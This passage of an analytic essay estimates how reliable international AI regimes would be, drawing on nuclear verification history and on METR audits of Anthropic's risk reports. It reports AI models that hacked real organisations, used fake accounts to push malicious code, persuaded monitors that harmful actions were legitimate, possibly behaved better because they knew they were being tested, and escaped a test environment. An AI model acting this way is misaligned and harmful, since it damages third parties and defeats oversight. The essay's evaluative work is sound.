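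Asking about carry-over would have exposed the weakness. Neither Britain nor the United States had much to gain from a naval race on the lakes, whereas the Washington treaty was meant to restrain five naval powers, some of them rivals in the Pacific. A 30% chance of carry-over would have given a forecast of 44%, but 30% is easy to choose now that everyone knows how the treaty ended. A fair test would need forecasts for many regimes, written down before the outcomes were known. Because 15 years is a long time to wait, forecasters could also predict earlier signs of trouble, such as a refused inspection or a late declaration.

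### False precision

In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) objects to numbers of this kind. The essay responds to what it calls a bidding war over the odds that AI will destroy humanity. Anthropic's head of alignment science had said 10%, and others cited Elon Musk at 20% and Dario Amodei at 10 to 25%. Gunitsky distinguishes risk, where past cases give a known distribution, from uncertainty, where there are no past cases to build one from. Gunitsky argues that existential threats involve uncertainty, so treating these percentages like lottery odds creates an illusion of precision.

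The same is true of the running example. Nobody has a set of past AI regimes from which to calculate a 30% chance of carry-over or a 10% failure rate. A figure of 44% looks measured, and people may repeat it long after forgetting where it came from.

Gunitsky allows numbers as long as everyone understands that they express subjective confidence, as they do in the example. Another reason to do the arithmetic comes from Scouras (2021), who argues in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that structured study of nuclear risk may produce insights useful for policy even if it never gives a precise figure. Scouras adds that analysts should state the uncertainty of every estimate, because people otherwise tend to assume it is negligible.

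For an AI regime, the useful insight is which assumption matters most. Start with an 80% probability of design, a 50% chance of carry-over and a 10% failure rate without it. The regime then has a 57% chance of holding. Now change one input at a time:

| Input | Range tried | Chance that the regime holds |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | 30% to 90% | 42% to 86% |
| Yearly failure rate without carry-over | 20% to 5% | 49% to 70% |
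| Probability of design | 44% to 89% | 53% to 58% |

A reader can reject every number in the last column and still learn that research on carry-over would be more useful than more argument about 1962. The order could change with different ranges. If planners had already narrowed carry-over to between 80 and 90%, the nuclear verdict would matter more than the remaining uncertainty about carry-over.

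The objection still partly applies to the structure of the calculation, because the example allows only two nuclear rates and one alternative, and holds each constant for 15 years. Varying the inputs cannot reveal a danger that the model leaves out. Planners should therefore trust the comparison between assumptions more than the final percentage, and publish a range together with the assumptions behind it.

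### Trials and exercises

Since carry-over matters most, planners should look for evidence about it before they rely on a regime. A clean record provides this evidence slowly. If the probability of design is 80%, ten years without a failure would raise the probability of carry-over from 30% to only 54%.

We could learn more in a few weeks from a verification trial. Suppose a member state deliberately hides three clusters of AI chips for inspectors to find. Suppose also that the inspectors have an 80% chance of finding each cluster if inspection works for AI as it does for nuclear material, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Finding all three is eight times as likely in the first case, so it would raise the chance that inspection carries over to AI from 30% to 77%, and the regime's chance of holding from 42% to 77%. Finding only one would cut the chance of carry-over to 9% and the chance of holding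 to 27%. These figures assume that the regime depends only on detection. It also needs members who will act when inspectors find cheating, which this trial wouldn't test.

Trials of nuclear verification have had mixed results. In 1967 the United States ran Field Test 34, in which inspectors watched technicians take apart real and fake warheads. Inspectors with more access were better at spotting the fakes, but also learned more secrets about the designs. In 1989 American scientists put a radiation detector on a missile launcher aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and identified the uranium and plutonium in a warhead. This showed that the detector worked on a weapon whose location the hosts had disclosed, but not that inspectors could find a hidden one.

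Crisis exercises test the people who have to respond. In June 1983 the American government ran a war game called Proud Prophet, using real war plans. The strategist Paul Bracken later reported that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger secretly took part. The American side tried limited nuclear strikes, expecting them to stop the fighting, but the other side escalated, and the game ended in a general nuclear war with half a billion dead. One game cannot establish the probability of escalation, and players may take risks that real leaders would refuse. But it can show that a plan works only if the enemy reacts as the planners hope.

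Exercises can also frighten rivals. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Members of an AI regime should announce their exercises in advance or, better, hold them jointly.

The closest AI equivalents so far are tests of the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published the results of two. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that another employee and a colleague from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI and found several new weaknesses.

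Two companies are a small sample, but both believed their safeguards worked, and both had gaps that an outsider could find in three weeks. Outsiders should look for gaps in an international regime's monitoring before states depend on it. After repairs, testers should attack the system again, because the earlier test did not cover the repaired version.

### Incident reports and independent barriers

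A record of incidents is useful only if people search for them thoroughly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic's first search missed one. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it found transcripts that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

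The missed incident came to light because someone outside the company was going to look. A regime could create the same incentive by requiring members to hand over raw records as well as their own summaries. It should also record the number of cases searched, since four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a far higher rate than four in 481 million.

Incidents also help show whether barriers fail together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use, but that was on in models available to about 50,000 contractors. It switched off both the filter that blocked dangerous requests and the logging that would have let reviewers find those requests later.

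The filter and the log were nominally two barriers, but they could fail together, as safeguards against a mistaken nuclear launch might. Planners of an AI regime should trace each safeguard back to the power supply, software, data and managers it depends on, and count safeguards that share a weak point as one.

### Outside audits

An auditor can check a company's evidence as well as its conclusion. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because later tests had shown that the model could not do the work. The weak argument is still a concern for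 the next report, when the same conclusion may no longer be correct.

Auditors need access, and their access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes an arrangement from October that gives six METR employees roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain agreed categories, and it makes the final decision on what falls into them. METR may still tell the public how much access it had.

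That last right soon proved useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the evidence behind them. International inspectors would face the same conflict between openness and secrecy that arose with warheads in Field Test 34.

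Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR also admits that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, which would probably disqualify a financial auditor. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings. An auditor under the company's influence would probably err in the company's favour, and several of METR's findings are unfavourable.

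### What METR concluded in October 2026

A review published that month examined whether an AI company had avoided catastrophe because of good safeguards, almost the same question that historians ask about the nuclear age. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they wrote it before the new access arrangement, when Anthropic could still have vetoed publication. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted it.

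METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But according to 春夏冬, the reviewers attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. For example, the company had used a test of covert abilities to judge whether a model could evade its monitors, but the test left out some tactics, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later used this kind of tactic in real incidents. Private examples of past misbehaviour led the reviewers to believe monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

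In terms of the running example, METR accepted that the yearly risk was low but rejected the company's explanation for it. Someone planning for future models needs to know why the risk is low, because safeguards might carry over to the next model, while the protection that comes from limited capability ends once a model is capable enough.

The early nuclear age offers a parallel. The United States and the Soviet Union did not fight a nuclear war between 1945 and 1949, partly because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons. Those years therefore provide no evidence about whether deterrence would work once both sides had the bomb.

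Developers are also trying to remove the limits that keep their models safe. Gunitsky compares the problem to civilian control of an army, where the capacities that make the army useful also allow it to defect. Rulers who fear a coup sometimes keep their armies divided and weak, accepting that they will fight less well. An AI company has little commercial reason to weaken its models in the same way.

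In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

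A good start could be misleading. Suppose the yearly risk begins at 0.1%, the design rate, and doubles every year as capabilities grow. The chance of getting through the first five years is 97%, and in hindsight they would give little cause for alarm. But the chance of getting through ten years is only 28%. More capable models may also be better at deceiving monitors, so safeguards could weaken as the danger grows. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

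Better behaviour in tests may not show that a model is safe either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. If a dangerous model is as likely to pass a test as a safe one, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the model is safe.

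People close to these systems also disagree about the role of luck. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe. Assessing that opinion, as with nuclear close calls, means asking which barriers stood between each smaller incident and a worse one.

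### Relying on a regime in stages

How much confidence a planner needs depends on what happens if the regime fails. Suppose relying on it brings a gain *G* if it holds and a loss *L* if it does not. Relying on it is worthwhile when the chance of holding is greater than

*L* / (*L* + *G*)

States can therefore begin with commitments that would cost them little if the regime failed, and add others as the evidence improves. The ratios here are invented:

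| Commitment | Loss if the regime fails, relative to the gain if it holds | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents and exchange warnings | Half | 33% |
| Pause the largest training runs for a limited time | Equal | 50% |
| Give up the means to catch up if a rival cheats | Four times | 80% |

If the probability of design is 80% and the chance of carry-over is 30%, the regime has a 42% chance of holding, which justifies only the first commitment. Finding all three hidden clusters would raise that chance to 77%, enough to justify a pause but not giving up the means to catch up. A state that kept those means would lose less if the regime failed, so it would need less confidence in the regime.

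Success in the early stages can mislead, because a rival has little reason to cheat on a reporting rule. Years of honest reports would be weak evidence of what that rival would do if a secret training run could decide the race. Members should therefore run the hardest trials, including searches for hidden clusters and short-notice visits to sensitive sites, while their commitments are still small. They would also need to repeat the trials when models or chips change substantially, and be willing to return to an earlier stage if the results get worse.
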